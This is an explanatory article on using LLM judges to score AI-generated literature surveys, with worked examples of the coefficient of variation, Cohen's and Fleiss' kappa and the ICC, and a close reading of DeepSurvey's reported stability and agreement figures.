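# Using LLM Judges to Grade Generated Scientific Surveys: Stability Across Repeated Runs and Agreement With Human Experts

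## How language models grade generated surveys

A scientific survey, or literature review, groups and compares the existing papers on a topic and identifies open questions. Since 2024, several research groups have built systems that produce generated surveys, which are surveys written by large language models (LLMs), the kind of software behind ChatGPT. *AutoSurvey* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an early design that many later systems build on. Its program searches a database of 530,000 computer science papers, drafts an outline from 1,200 of them, writes the subsections in parallel from 60 retrieved papers each, and then edits the transitions between them.

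Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepSurvey* that their system writes a survey in about 23 minutes for about 47 cents. Getting experts to read the surveys is harder. The same team compared five systems on 25 topics, which makes 125 surveys even without repeated runs, but asked human experts to compare surveys on only six topics. Experts also have more of their own reading to do. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SurveyWeave*, counted an average of 580 new papers a week in four computer science categories of the preprint server arXiv in early 2023, and 1,377 a week in early 2026. *LitReview Arena* (2026), a platform where experts vote between competing reviews, calls collecting such votes "resource-intensive".

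Developers therefore leave most of the reading to an LLM judge, which is another large language model prompted to score or compare texts. Most of what researchers know about such judges comes from short texts. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* that the texts in seven well-known tests of LLM judges average between 94 and 446 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The surveys in their own collection average 28,758 tokens, or roughly 20,000 words.

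### What a judge receives and returns

Chen and colleagues represent a judge as a function, J(I, C) = (e, z), where I is the instruction, C is the text or texts to judge, e is an optional explanation and z is the verdict. If C contains one text, z is usually a number, for example from 1 to 10, called a pointwise score. If C contains two texts, z is a pairwise verdict of A, B or Tie.

The instruction usually contains a rubric, a set of written criteria with a description of what each score means. A typical prompt in *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026), a separate project from DeepSurvey, supplies the topic, the full survey, a definition of relevance and five score descriptions, and asks for a score from 1 to 5. Some developers use a score-only prompt, which asks for just the number. Others use a score-with-explanation prompt. The one in *Deep Literature Survey Automation with an Iterative Workflow*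 (2025) requires the judge to analyse the survey and justify its score with specific examples.

The judge normally sees the survey but not the papers it cites, so a fluent paragraph that misreports its source can earn a good content score. The prompt in *InsightRAG* (2026) forbids the judge from claiming that a source supports a statement unless the judge has access to that source. Developers usually check citations in a separate step.

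When a judge scores texts one at a time (pointwise), it may apply the scale more generously to one text than to the next. *Reading Between the Citations* (2026) prefers pairwise comparison for this reason. But judges can favour a text because of its position in the pair. Chen and colleagues present each pair to the judge in both orders and average the results. Pairwise comparison also requires more judgements. For five systems, it takes ten comparisons per topic, or twenty if each pair runs in both orders, while pointwise scoring takes five scores.

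Sampling temperature affects both kinds of verdict. For each token it writes, an LLM computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales before drawing. If a judge about to write its score gives a 70% probability to "8" and 30% to "7", it returns 7 about three times in ten at temperature 1 and about 16% of the time at 0.5. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token, 8. The model still gives 7 a 30% probability, but the scores no longer show it.

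The temperature used for the judge varies between papers. Chen and colleagues run every judge at 0, while Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) use 0.5 in *SGSimEval*. Wang and colleagues report a temperature of 1 for their model calls, apparently including those for judging. Yang and colleagues list temperatures for the stages that draft and revise a survey, but not for the judge.

A judge can give very consistent scores and still be wrong. Suppose a judge rewards long reference lists and little else. Survey A cites 300 papers, half of them off topic, while Survey B cites 90 well-chosen papers and explains where they disagree. The judge grades each survey ten times and gives A a 9 and B a 6 every time, even though experts in the field would rank B higher.

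This judge is perfectly stable, meaning that its output does not change when it grades the same text repeatedly. It has poor validity because its scores do not reflect the quality they are supposed to measure. Yang and colleagues report a coefficient of variation (spread relative to the mean) of 0.244% for stability and a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.646 with human experts for validity. Repeated grading differs from regeneration, where the system writes a new survey on the same topic before the judge scores it. With regeneration, the spread in scores includes variation from both the writing system and the judge.

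### Putting a long document in front of the judge

The simplest method is to put the whole survey in the judge's prompt. Current models have long enough context windows for this, and Guo and colleagues gave their judge a window of 128,000 tokens. Another method is to score each chapter separately and average the scores. This ensures that the judge processes every chapter, but a judge given one chapter at a time cannot detect that chapter 7 repeats chapter 3. Developers can also give the judge a human-written survey on the same topic for comparison.

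In *SurveyBench*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried all three on 20 topics. The table gives their average content scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Author of the surveys | Whole document | Chapter by chapter | Whole document beside a human survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4.97 | 4.81 | 4.42 |
| AutoSurvey | 5.00 | 4.96 | 4.03 |
| SurveyForge | 5.00 | 4.98 | 4.03 |
| LLM×MapReduce-V2 | 5.00 | 4.97 | 4.20 |
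| Human experts | 4.94 | 4.67 | 5 (fixed in advance) |

Without a reference, the human surveys come last in both columns. This result is hard to trust, because Sun and colleagues had chosen these surveys as high-quality examples, and one had over 4,000 citations. Giving the judge a human survey, as in the last column, changes the ranking of the systems as well as the general level of the scores, even though the rubrics are from the same family. OpenAI Deep Research, a general research agent, moves from the lowest of the four systems to the highest.

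Sun and colleagues also had a model answer quiz questions using only a survey's text. OpenAI Deep Research led on five of the seven kinds of general question, which gives the last column some support. But it did worse than LLM×MapReduce-V2 on detailed questions about particular topics, and an LLM graded the quizzes too. The last column also cannot show a system beating the human authors, because the human score is 5 by definition.

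Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SurveyEval*, use a human survey as an anchor for the same reason. They argue that a judge with only a rubric tends to be lenient and produce "score saturation", where everything scores near the top. With the anchor, the seven systems they test average between 2.53 and 4.14 out of 5 on computer science topics. That is a much wider spread, but they report no rubric-only scores for the same surveys, so some of the spread may come from weaker systems in the sample.

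Zhang and colleagues object that comparing a generated survey with a single human-written reference biases the grade towards similarity to that reference, even though there can be several good ways to organise a field. Their evaluation combines judgments with and without references. References also don't help every judge. On survey structure, Chen and colleagues found that reference material raised Qwen3-Max's agreement with expert preferences from 71% to 82% of pairs but lowered GPT-5.2's from 42% to 31%.

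Guo and colleagues adjust the judge's score after the judging, based on how similar the generated survey is to a human one. They replace the judge's score Q with 5s + (1 − s)Q, where s is the similarity between the two surveys. A survey that scores 3 with a similarity of 0.8 ends up with 4.6. This formula gives the human survey a perfect score of 5, and it brings the systems' scores closer together, shrinking the gap between AutoSurvey and SurveyForge from 0.48 points to 0.21. A second version replaces the 5 with the judge's score for the human survey.

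### From three criteria to eleven

AutoSurvey introduced the rubric that later work borrowed most. Wang and colleagues had several LLMs draft criteria from a collection of good surveys, and human experts then refined them. The rubric scores coverage, structure and relevance from 1 to 5. A survey earns a 5 for coverage if it "comprehensively covers all key and peripheral topics". A judge without a reference has to rely on its training to identify those topics.

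Wang and colleagues checked the rubric by comparing model rankings of 20 generated surveys with rankings by three PhD students who had written surveys on LLMs. Combining three judge models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro) gave the closest match, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.54, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Wang and colleagues call the result a reliable proxy for human judgment. That seems too strong, because with only 20 surveys the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.79.

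Scores were already close to the maximum of 5. AutoSurvey's longest surveys scored 4.73 for coverage, 4.33 for structure and 4.86 for relevance, while human surveys of that length scored 5.00, 4.66 and 5.00. When Yang and colleagues reran the protocol in 2026, AutoSurvey and DeepSurvey both scored 5 on all three criteria. Guo and colleagues had earlier found that AutoSurvey and SurveyForge tied at 5.00 on coverage and relevance.

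Yang and colleagues attribute this saturation to progress, arguing that the rubric suited an earlier generation of models and that current systems all meet its top descriptions. That is probably part of the explanation, but lenient judging must also contribute. The near-perfect marks in Sun and colleagues' reference-free tests fell by up to a full point when the judge had a human survey for comparison, even though the texts had not changed. A stability test alone would not reveal this leniency, because a judge that gives everything a 5 is perfectly stable.

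DeepSurvey's replacement has eleven sub-scores, each from 1 to 10, in three groups. Each group score is the plain average of its sub-scores, and the total is 0.4 × Core Quality + 0.2 × Writing Quality + 0.4 × Content Depth. The table shows the scores of DeepSurvey and its closest rival.

| Group | Sub-scores | Weight | DeepSurvey | SurveyForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Quality | synthesis, organization, comprehensiveness, relevance | 0.4 | 8.865 | 8.616 |
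| Writing Quality | readability, academic rigor, clarity and coherence | 0.2 | 8.183 | 8.153 |
| Content Depth | critical analysis, novelty and insights, specificity, future directions | 0.4 | 7.897 | 7.485 |
| Total | | | 8.341 | 8.071 |

Yang and colleagues adapted this from an earlier system, Agentic AutoSurvey, which weighted the groups 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. They moved weight to depth because they expect AI research agents to read the surveys, and such agents already have the broad background. They also built DeepSurvey to deliver depth, which supplies about 60% of its lead over SurveyForge. DeepSurvey still leads under the old weights, by 0.24 points instead of 0.27.

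Every sub-score has ten written levels. The lowest level of the synthesis scale describes a survey that is "a disconnected list of papers". Neighbouring levels are much harder to tell apart near the top of a scale. On relevance, a 9 requires "no discernible digressions" and a 10 requires "no off-topic content whatsoever", and it is not obvious how a human or a model would distinguish them.

The longer scale spreads the systems out, with totals from 5.69 to 8.34, but unevenly. On relevance, four of the five systems still score between 9.1 and 9.4. DeepSurvey ranks first, 0.27 points ahead of SurveyForge and 0.38 ahead of AutoSurvey. Leads this small are meaningful only if the judge's scores vary by much less across repeated runs.

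## What the reliability statistics measure and when they mislead

Yang and colleagues use three statistics to argue that their judge is reliable: the coefficient of variation (CV) for repeated scores, Cohen's kappa for agreement between two raters, and Fleiss' kappa for agreement within a panel. All three are simple to compute but easy to misread, as small examples can show.

### The coefficient of variation

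Suppose a judge grades one unchanged survey three times and returns totals of 8.30, 8.34 and 8.36. The mean is 8.333. The scores lie 0.033 below it, 0.007 above it and 0.027 above it. Squaring these distances and adding them gives 0.00187. Dividing by two (one fewer than the number of scores) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.031. The CV is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean:

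CV = 100 × 0.031 / 8.333 = 0.37%

Three runs are very few for estimating a spread. Some software divides the sum of squared deviations by three instead of two, which would lower the CV to 0.30%. Sampling error is a bigger problem. If the judge's scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.016 to 0.19, which corresponds to a CV between 0.2% and 2.3%.

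The coefficient of variation (CV) can mislead here because it divides the standard deviation by the mean, which makes sense only when zero means none of the quantity, as with weight or length. A rubric from 1 to 10 has no such zero. If the developers relabelled the same ten levels 0 to 9, the mean would drop to 7.33 and the CV would rise to 0.42%, without any change in the judge's scoring. Dividing by the mean also makes weak systems look less stable than strong ones with the same standard deviation. In the DeepSurvey comparison, a standard deviation of 0.031 would be 0.37% of the highest total, 8.34, but 0.54% of the lowest, 5.69.

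A judge that gives everything a 5 has a CV of zero. Real judges rarely go that far, but generous scoring still lowers the CV, because scores near the top of the scale have less room to vary and a high mean makes the denominator larger. The difference between two judges' CVs therefore partly reflects how generous they are.

Averaging also hides changes. An average of DeepSurvey's four Core Quality sub-scores over twelve surveys would combine 48 grades. If the judge changes one of them by a full point between runs, the average moves by 1/48, or 0.021. If it raises ten sub-scores by a point and lowers ten others by a point, the average does not move, even though more than 40% of the grades are different. When the changes are independent, the standard deviation of the average is about a seventh of that of a single sub-score (the square root of 48 is 6.9). A low CV for an average therefore supports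 comparing systems on that average, but it is much weaker evidence that the grade of any one survey is stable.

Yang and colleagues compare their judge's CV with a threshold of 5%, which is too loose for leads as small as DeepSurvey's. For totals around 8.2, a CV of 5% is a standard deviation of 0.41. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 0.58. If two surveys' true scores differed by 0.27, which is DeepSurvey's average lead over SurveyForge, a single run would put them in the wrong order about one time in three. With the standard deviation of 0.031 from the example, the difference would have a standard deviation of 0.043 and the order would practically never change. Yang and colleagues' judge has a CV far below 5%, so this doesn't undermine their result, but a judge too noisy to rank such close surveys reliably could also meet the threshold.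 It would be more useful to report the gap divided by the standard deviation.

### Cohen's kappa

Pairwise verdicts are labels and have no mean or standard deviation. The obvious statistic is the percentage of pairs on which the judge and the expert give the same verdict. The trouble is that two raters can match often without any skill, especially if both use one label most of the time. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction:

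κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matches and p_e is the share expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the largest value that agreement could take.

In the following invented example, an expert and an LLM judge each compare 24 pairs of surveys.

| | Judge: A | Judge: B | Judge: Tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: A | 16 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
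| Expert: B | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Expert: Tie | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 4 | 2 | 24 |

The matches on the diagonal total 16 + 3 + 1 = 20, so p_o = 20/24 = 0.833. p_e is the agreement expected if both raters kept their label totals but assigned the labels at random. They would then both choose A on 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.3% of the pairs, B on 2.8%, and Tie on 0.7%, so p_e = 0.597. Kappa is therefore (0.833 − 0.597) / (1 − 0.597) = 0.59.

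If both raters had used each label eight times and still matched on 20 pairs, p_e would be 1/3 and kappa would be 0.75. Kappa is lower in the table, with the same number of matches, because the uneven mix of labels makes more matches likely by chance. A judge that always answered A would match the expert on 18 of the 24 pairs in the table, only two fewer than the actual judge, but on only eight pairs if the labels were evenly mixed. Its kappa would be zero in both cases.

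A kappa from 24 verdicts is very imprecise. The usual formula for its standard error is √(p_o(1 − p_o)/n) / (1 − p_e), where n is the number of items. For the table this gives 0.189, so the approximate 95% interval (kappa ± 1.96 standard errors) runs from 0.22 to 0.96. Bland (2015), in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, advises using this interval only when there are more than about five matches and more than about five mismatches. The table has four mismatches, so these limits are rough.

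The formula, which comes from Cohen's original paper, is also slightly wrong. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, showed that it rests on contradictory assumptions and usually makes the interval too wide. In their example with 200 cases, the old formula gives a variance of 0.0038 and the corrected one 0.0029. For the 24 verdicts above, the corrected formula still gives a wide interval, 0.23 to 0.95, because the small number of items matters much more than the choice of formula.

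Even this few items can show that the judge is doing better than chance, since the interval for kappa, 0.22 to 0.96, excludes zero. But Artstein and Poesio (2008), in their survey of agreement statistics, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, quote Cohen's remark that "to know merely that κ is beyond chance is trivial". A developer needs to know whether the judge is good enough to stand in for an expert, and the interval is too wide to settle that, because it includes both plainly adequate and plainly inadequate levels of agreement. With the same label totals, one more match would raise kappa from 0.59 to 0.69, and one fewer would lower it to 0.48. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on either side would take about 330 verdicts with the same pattern.

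Even that interval assumes the verdicts are independent. If the 24 verdicts are answers to four questions about each of six survey pairs, an expert who likes one survey will probably favour it on several questions. The verdicts then provide less information than 24 separate comparisons would, so the true interval is wider still.

### Why the mix of verdicts matters

Bland uses a simple model to show how strongly kappa depends on label frequencies. The model has two labels, and each rater independently picks the correct one with the same probability, whichever label it is. The table below applies the model to raters who are right 90% of the time. They agree on 82% of the pairs in every row, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%.

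| Pairs in which survey A is better | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 75% | 82% | 0.57 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.39 |
| 95% | 82% | 0.25 |

Kappa depends on the mix of verdicts, so it can fall even when the raters are equally good. A developer who tests a strong system against a weak baseline can get a low kappa from a good judge because nearly every verdict favours the new system. Comparing well-matched systems would give a more even mix of verdicts but wouldn't necessarily raise kappa, because those comparisons are harder and the judge would probably be right less often.

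*Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, a short note on planning reliability studies, recommends balancing the numbers of positive and negative cases to make kappa easier to interpret. But Bland points out that if a study includes more of the rare cases than the population does, its kappa will be higher than the same raters would get in ordinary use. So a kappa measured on hand-picked, evenly matched pairs does not apply to a leaderboard where one system wins 90% of the time.

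Researchers disagree about whether any of this is a defect. Bland writes that the drop in kappa "causes grief for a lot of users". Artstein and Poesio think the drop is justified, because reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and raters who almost always choose the common label have given little evidence that they can. They show that when one of two labels is rare, kappa is close to the share of one rater's rare labels that the other rater also chose. For example, a judge and an expert comparing 100 pairs might both prefer the new system 92 times, both prefer the old one four times, and disagree four times, twice in each direction. They agree on 96% of the pairs, but kappa is only 0.65. The expert preferred the old system in six pairs, and the judge agreed on four of them, or 67%.

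Artstein and Poesio have the better argument for validating a judge, because the rare verdicts are the cases where the new system lost, and a judge that misses them isn't much use to the system's developers. But their argument also means that kappas can't be compared between studies with different mixes of verdicts, and that a kappa is hard to interpret without the label totals.

An older coefficient, S, does not depend on the mix of labels. It assumes that raters choosing at random would use every label equally often, so p_e is always one divided by the number of labels. For 20 matches in 24 with three labels, S is 0.75. Artstein and Poesio object that anyone can raise S by adding labels that nobody uses. If the form in the example had offered a fourth label, "cannot decide", that neither rater chose, S would have been 0.78.

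On a small sample, kappa can fall to zero even when raters agree on most answers. Takami, Tateisi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions*, had two people mark AI models' answers to ten open-ended mathematics questions from a Japanese school assessment. The markers agreed on seven of the ten answers for both GPT-4o and GPT-5, but kappa was 0.40 for GPT-4o and 0.00 for GPT-5. Takami and colleagues attribute this to the uneven mix of labels. More exactly, the two markers' pass rates for GPT-5 averaged 85%, which together with a kappa of zero implies that one marker accepted all ten answers and the other accepted seven. When one rater uses a single label, the agreement expected by chance (p_e) always equals the observed agreement (p_o), so kappa is zero regardless of what the other rater does. The zero therefore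 doesn't show how well the markers could have agreed on a batch with more wrong answers.

### Fleiss' kappa for a panel

Cohen's kappa works for exactly two raters. Fleiss (1971), in *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters*, extended the idea to more than two raters. Each item must have the same number of raters, but they need not be the same people, so the statistic suits projects in which different experts read different surveys.

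The calculation starts from a table with the number of votes for each label. Here four raters judge five pairs of surveys.

| Survey pair | A | B | Tie | Agreeing pairs of raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 of 6 | 0.5 |
| Total votes | 11 | 8 | 1 | 24 of 30 | 0.8 |

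Four raters form six pairs of raters. If all four give the same verdict, all six pairs agree. If they split three to one, only the three pairs within the majority agree, so the agreement on that item is 0.5. In general, the agreement on one item is the sum of m(m − 1) over the labels, divided by n(n − 1), where m is the number of votes for a label and n is the number of raters. For the fourth survey pair, this is (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 3) = 0.5. The mean agreement over the five items is 0.8.

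Chance agreement comes from the pooled votes. Of the 20 votes, 55% are for A, 40% for B and 5% for Tie. Two votes drawn at random with these frequencies would match with probability 0.55² + 0.40² + 0.05² = 0.465. The last step is the same as Cohen's:

κ = (0.8 − 0.465) / (1 − 0.465) = 0.63

With two raters, Fleiss' kappa is not exactly the same as Cohen's kappa, because chance agreement is calculated from pooled label totals in Fleiss' version and from each rater's own totals in Cohen's. Artstein and Poesio explain that Fleiss had generalised a different coefficient, Scott's pi, and that calling the result kappa has caused confusion ever since. The difference is usually small. In their example, where two people agree on 70 of 100 items but use the two labels in somewhat different proportions, Cohen's kappa is 0.348 and Scott's pi is 0.341. Still, the difference is a reason not to read much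 into a gap of a few hundredths between an average Cohen's kappa and a Fleiss' kappa in the same paper.

The vote table does not record who cast which vote, and this matters more when one of the raters is an LLM. Suppose the LLM judge cast both dissenting votes in the table. Then the three experts agreed on every item, and Cohen's kappa between any two of them is 1. The judge matched them on three of the five items, and its Cohen's kappa with each expert is 0.33. Fleiss' kappa for the group is 0.63, and it would be the same if two of the experts had cast the dissenting votes and the judge had always sided with the majority. A mixed panel can therefore have a respectable Fleiss' kappa even when the judge is the only source of disagreement.

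Both kappas also assume that the raters worked independently. Artstein and Poesio warn that colleagues who have worked together for a long time may agree because they know what the research is for, not because the written criteria are clear. Even when raters work independently, their agreement doesn't establish validity, since they can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

### Putting the judge in an expert's seat

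Agreement within a mixed panel of experts and an LLM judge is more informative when compared with agreement among experts alone. In a replacement test, researchers compute Fleiss' kappa for an all-expert panel, replace one expert with the LLM judge, and compute it again. If kappa hardly changes, they conclude that the judge can stand in for an expert. They usually repeat this for each expert and average the results, because replacing the expert who disagrees most with the others can easily raise kappa.

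The test is less demanding than it looks, because only three of the six pairs of raters in a panel of four include the new member. The other three pairs are all experts, and their agreement is unchanged. Suppose the experts agree at a kappa of 0.66 and use the three labels about equally often, while the new member picks A, B or Tie at random. Three pairs have a kappa of about 0.66 and three have a kappa of about zero, so the panel still has a kappa of about 0.33. If the experts' labels instead follow the uneven 18–4–2 mix from the earlier example, the random rater also changes the pooled label frequencies, and the panel's kappa is about 0.22.

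Yang and colleagues ran this control and found panel agreement of 0.246 with a random rater included, although that rater's average Cohen's kappa with individual experts was −0.002. A panel that includes a random rater can therefore score well above zero, so a result should be compared with this baseline as well as with the all-expert figure.

The same dilution occurs with a mediocre judge. If three experts agree with each other at 0.66 and the judge agrees with each of them at only 0.40, Fleiss' kappa for the panel of four is about 0.53. In a panel of this size, kappa changes by roughly half as much as the judge's agreement with the experts, so a drop of 0.02 in kappa means a drop of about 0.04 in that agreement. The dilution is greater in larger panels because the share of pairs that include any one rater is two divided by the number of raters, which is two thirds for a panel of three and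 one fifth for a panel of ten.

A successful replacement is also limited evidence of the judge's quality, because a judge that reliably reproduces the most common opinion will agree with the panel better than a knowledgeable expert who sometimes notices what the others missed. The average Cohen's kappa between the judge and each expert is more direct and avoids the dilution, but it still favors a judge that reproduces the most common opinion.

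### When another coefficient fits better

Kappa counts every mismatch equally. Fleiss and colleagues recommend it when all disagreements are equally serious, and weighted kappa when some are more serious than others. Weighted kappa arguably suits A/B/Tie verdicts better, because when the expert prefers A, a judge that answers Tie is closer than one that answers B. It multiplies each kind of mismatch by a weight, then subtracts the ratio of observed to chance disagreement from one. If a mismatch between A and B has a weight of 1 and any mismatch involving a Tie has a weight of 0.5, the 24 verdicts in the earlier table have an observed disagreement of 0.125 and a chance disagreement of 0.326, so weighted kappa is 0.62, compared with 0.59 for unweighted kappa.

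Unweighted kappa treats rubric scores of 4 and 5 as a complete disagreement, the same as scores of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa can count larger gaps as worse disagreements, but different weights give different values for the same data, so researchers should choose the weights before they see the results. Cicchetti and Fleiss found by simulation that weighted kappa needs between 20 and 100 cases, depending on the number of points on the scale. Small expert studies often have about 20 cases or fewer.

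Krippendorff's alpha uses the same ratio of observed to chance disagreement, but it works with any number of raters, any measure of distance between labels, and missing ratings, so it is the natural choice when some experts skip some surveys. When no ratings are missing and all mismatches count equally, alpha nearly equals Fleiss' kappa, differing only by a correction for small samples. For the five survey pairs above, alpha is 0.64 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.63. Yang and colleagues say they report only Fleiss' kappa because the two are nearly equal, which is reasonable for complete A/B/Tie data.

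When raters give numbers, the usual choice is between a correlation and an intraclass correlation (ICC). Suppose an expert scores four surveys 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the judge scores them 7, 8, 9 and 10. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is a perfect 1, because it ignores the judge's two extra points. The ICC for absolute agreement does not ignore them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use this formula for a single rater:

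ICC = (MS_I − MS_E) / (MS_I + (k − 1)MS_E + (k/n)(MS_R − MS_E))

In the formula, n is the number of items and k the number of raters. MS_I measures the variation between items, MS_R the variation between raters' average scores, and MS_E the variation left after accounting for both. In the example, MS_I is 3.33, MS_R is 8 and MS_E is 0, so the ICC is 3.33 / (3.33 + 4) = 0.45. Another version measures the reliability of the raters' average score instead of a single rater's, which is 0.63 for the same data. *Intraclass correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979) distinguishes six forms, so a paper that reports "the ICC" without naming the form omits important information.

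The ICC has a problem similar to the label-frequency problem. It compares disagreement between raters with the differences between items, so it falls when the items are alike. If every survey in a study scores between 8.5 and 9, two raters can always be within half a point of each other and still have an ICC near zero. Pooling very different material raises the ICC. Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six language models score 150 texts from six benchmarks. Both groups looked highly reliable on the pooled texts, but the models agreed much less with each other on the open-ended writing tasks, which are the closest to surveys. Across all the tasks, the models' average scores agreed best with the students' on a scale from 0 to 5 and worst on a scale from 0 to 10. None of the texts was a literature survey, so the scale result is only weak evidence that ten-level rubrics like DeepSurvey's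 may reduce agreement somewhat.

A rank correlation such as Spearman's is the right statistic when only the order of the systems matters. A team that wants to know which of several systems is best, for example, can accept a judge that scores every system two points too high. Spearman's correlation replaces the scores with ranks and correlates those. It is coarse when there are few systems. If a judge swaps two neighbours in a ranking of five, the correlation is 0.9, and no value between 0.9 and 1 is possible without ties. It also doesn't show whether the swapped systems' scores differed by two points or by two hundredths of a point.

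### What counts as "substantial" agreement

Papers often describe kappa values in words, most commonly using the scale from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. Its labels are "fair" for values from 0.21 to 0.40, "moderate" from 0.41 to 0.60, "substantial" from 0.61 to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. Landis and Koch introduced these labels to discuss one example, in which two neurologists classified patients who might have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 64 of 149 patients in Winnipeg, a kappa of about 0.21. Landis and Koch gave no derivation for the boundaries and called them "clearly arbitrary".

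Other fields have other conventions. Bland prefers a version by the statistician Douglas Altman, in which 0.61 to 0.80 is "good", partly because "almost perfect" seems too flattering for 0.81. Artstein and Poesio report that most researchers in computational linguistics follow a stricter rule from Klaus Krippendorff, who developed alpha to analyze texts. Under that rule, values above 0.8 are reliable and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow tentative conclusions. Krippendorff later described even 0.8 as a low standard. Yang and colleagues' kappa of 0.646 is "substantial" on the original scale, "good" on Altman's, and too low for even a tentative conclusion under Krippendorff's rule.

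The words also conceal the uncertainty. The interval from 0.22 to 0.96 for the 24 invented verdicts covers everything from "fair" to "almost perfect".

A fixed threshold for kappa makes little sense because the mix of labels can move kappa from 0.64 to 0.25 without any change in the raters. A better standard is the experts' agreement with each other on the same items (the human-human baseline), since an unusual mix of labels or an unclear rubric will usually lower both this baseline and the judge's kappa. Newer measures of judge-human agreement build on the same comparison. But a small sample makes the baseline as imprecise as the judge's kappa. On 24 verdicts with the 18–4–2 mix, a single verdict accounts for the difference between a judge's kappa of 0.59 and an expert's kappa of 0.69.

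## Grading the same text again: how far scores move

Yang and colleagues chose their judge largely for its stability. They had two families of models, OpenAI's GPT series and Xiaomi's open MiMo series, repeatedly score the same surveys generated by AutoSurvey and DeepSurvey. They tested each family with a score-only prompt and a score-with-explanation prompt, for four configurations in total. MiMo with the score-only prompt had the lowest coefficient of variation, 0.244%, which is below the 5% they treat as acceptable. MiMo is also cheap to run and other researchers can download it, so they used this configuration for their main evaluation.

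### Where the 0.244% comes from

Each headline figure is the mean of two CVs for the total score, one for AutoSurvey's surveys and one for DeepSurvey's.

| Judge and prompt | CV, AutoSurvey's surveys | CV, DeepSurvey's surveys | Headline CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo, score only | 0.355% | 0.133% | 0.244% |
| GPT, score only | 0.176% | 0.382% | 0.279% |
| GPT, score with explanation | 0.527% | 0.452% | 0.49% |
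| MiMo, score with explanation | 0.239% | 1.822% | 1.03% |

With the score-only prompt, the MiMo judge's scores varied less on DeepSurvey's surveys, and the GPT judge's scores varied less on AutoSurvey's. Differences like these mean little when they come from only a few runs.

Yang and colleagues don't give the number of runs for this test. They describe the spread as "per-sample", which would mean calculating it separately for each survey, but the published numbers fit a different procedure. When the GPT judge with explanations graded AutoSurvey's surveys on Core Quality, the standard deviation was 0.087, the range was 0.167 and the largest distance from the mean was 0.097. Three run averages reproduce all of these figures if the second and third are 1/24 and 4/24 of a point above the first. The ranges for the three groups of sub-scores are also all multiples of 1/48 of a point, the smallest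 possible step in an average of four whole-number sub-scores over twelve surveys. The most likely explanation for these numbers is that each judge graded about twelve surveys per system three times, and that Yang and colleagues averaged the scores within each run before measuring the spread, though they don't say so.

The same arithmetic suggests that the test used an older rubric. In one row, the scores range by 0.417 for Core Quality, 0.083 for Writing Quality, zero for Content Depth and 0.267 for the total. Under DeepSurvey's current weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the total could not have moved by more than 0.183, but Agentic AutoSurvey's weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.267. Agentic AutoSurvey's rubric also had four writing sub-scores, which fits the steps of 1/48, while DeepSurvey's current rubric has three. The surveys may have been older too. Dividing each standard deviation by its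 CV gives the mean score, which for the chosen judge is about 8.2 for AutoSurvey's surveys and at most 7.9 for DeepSurvey's, whereas DeepSurvey scores higher in the main results.

So the 0.244% probably describes a total score that Yang and colleagues no longer use. This only slightly weakens their argument. Even if all three groups had moved in the same direction, the chosen judge's average total under the current weights would have changed by less than 0.1 between runs for either system, compared with DeepSurvey's lead of 0.27 over SurveyForge.

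If the judge's score changes on different surveys are independent, the standard deviation for a single survey is √12, or about 3.5, times that of the 12-survey average. For the chosen judge, this means a CV of roughly 1.2% for one of AutoSurvey's surveys and 0.5% for one of DeepSurvey's. Sub-scores vary more than totals. The same judge's average Content Depth score for DeepSurvey's surveys differed by 0.146 between the lowest and highest of the three runs, a net change of seven points across 48 grades.

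### The main results vary more

Yang and colleagues also report the spread across repeated runs of their main comparison on 25 topics. The last three columns of the table are coefficients of variation (CVs).

| System | Total score, mean ± SD | Total | Least steady sub-score | Citation precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSurvey | 8.341 ± 0.066 | 0.8% | 6.3% (specificity) | 8.7% / 7.5% |
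| SurveyForge | 8.071 ± 0.106 | 1.3% | 7.6% (novelty and insights) | 6.8% / 9.9% |
| AutoSurvey | 7.958 ± 0.173 | 2.2% | 9.6% (future directions) | 1.2% / 0.5% |
| SurveyX | 6.993 ± 0.036 | 0.5% | 10.6% (academic rigor) | 4.8% / 7.4% |
| LiRA | 5.687 ± 0.184 | 3.2% | 10.3% (comprehensiveness) | 4.3% / 2.1% |

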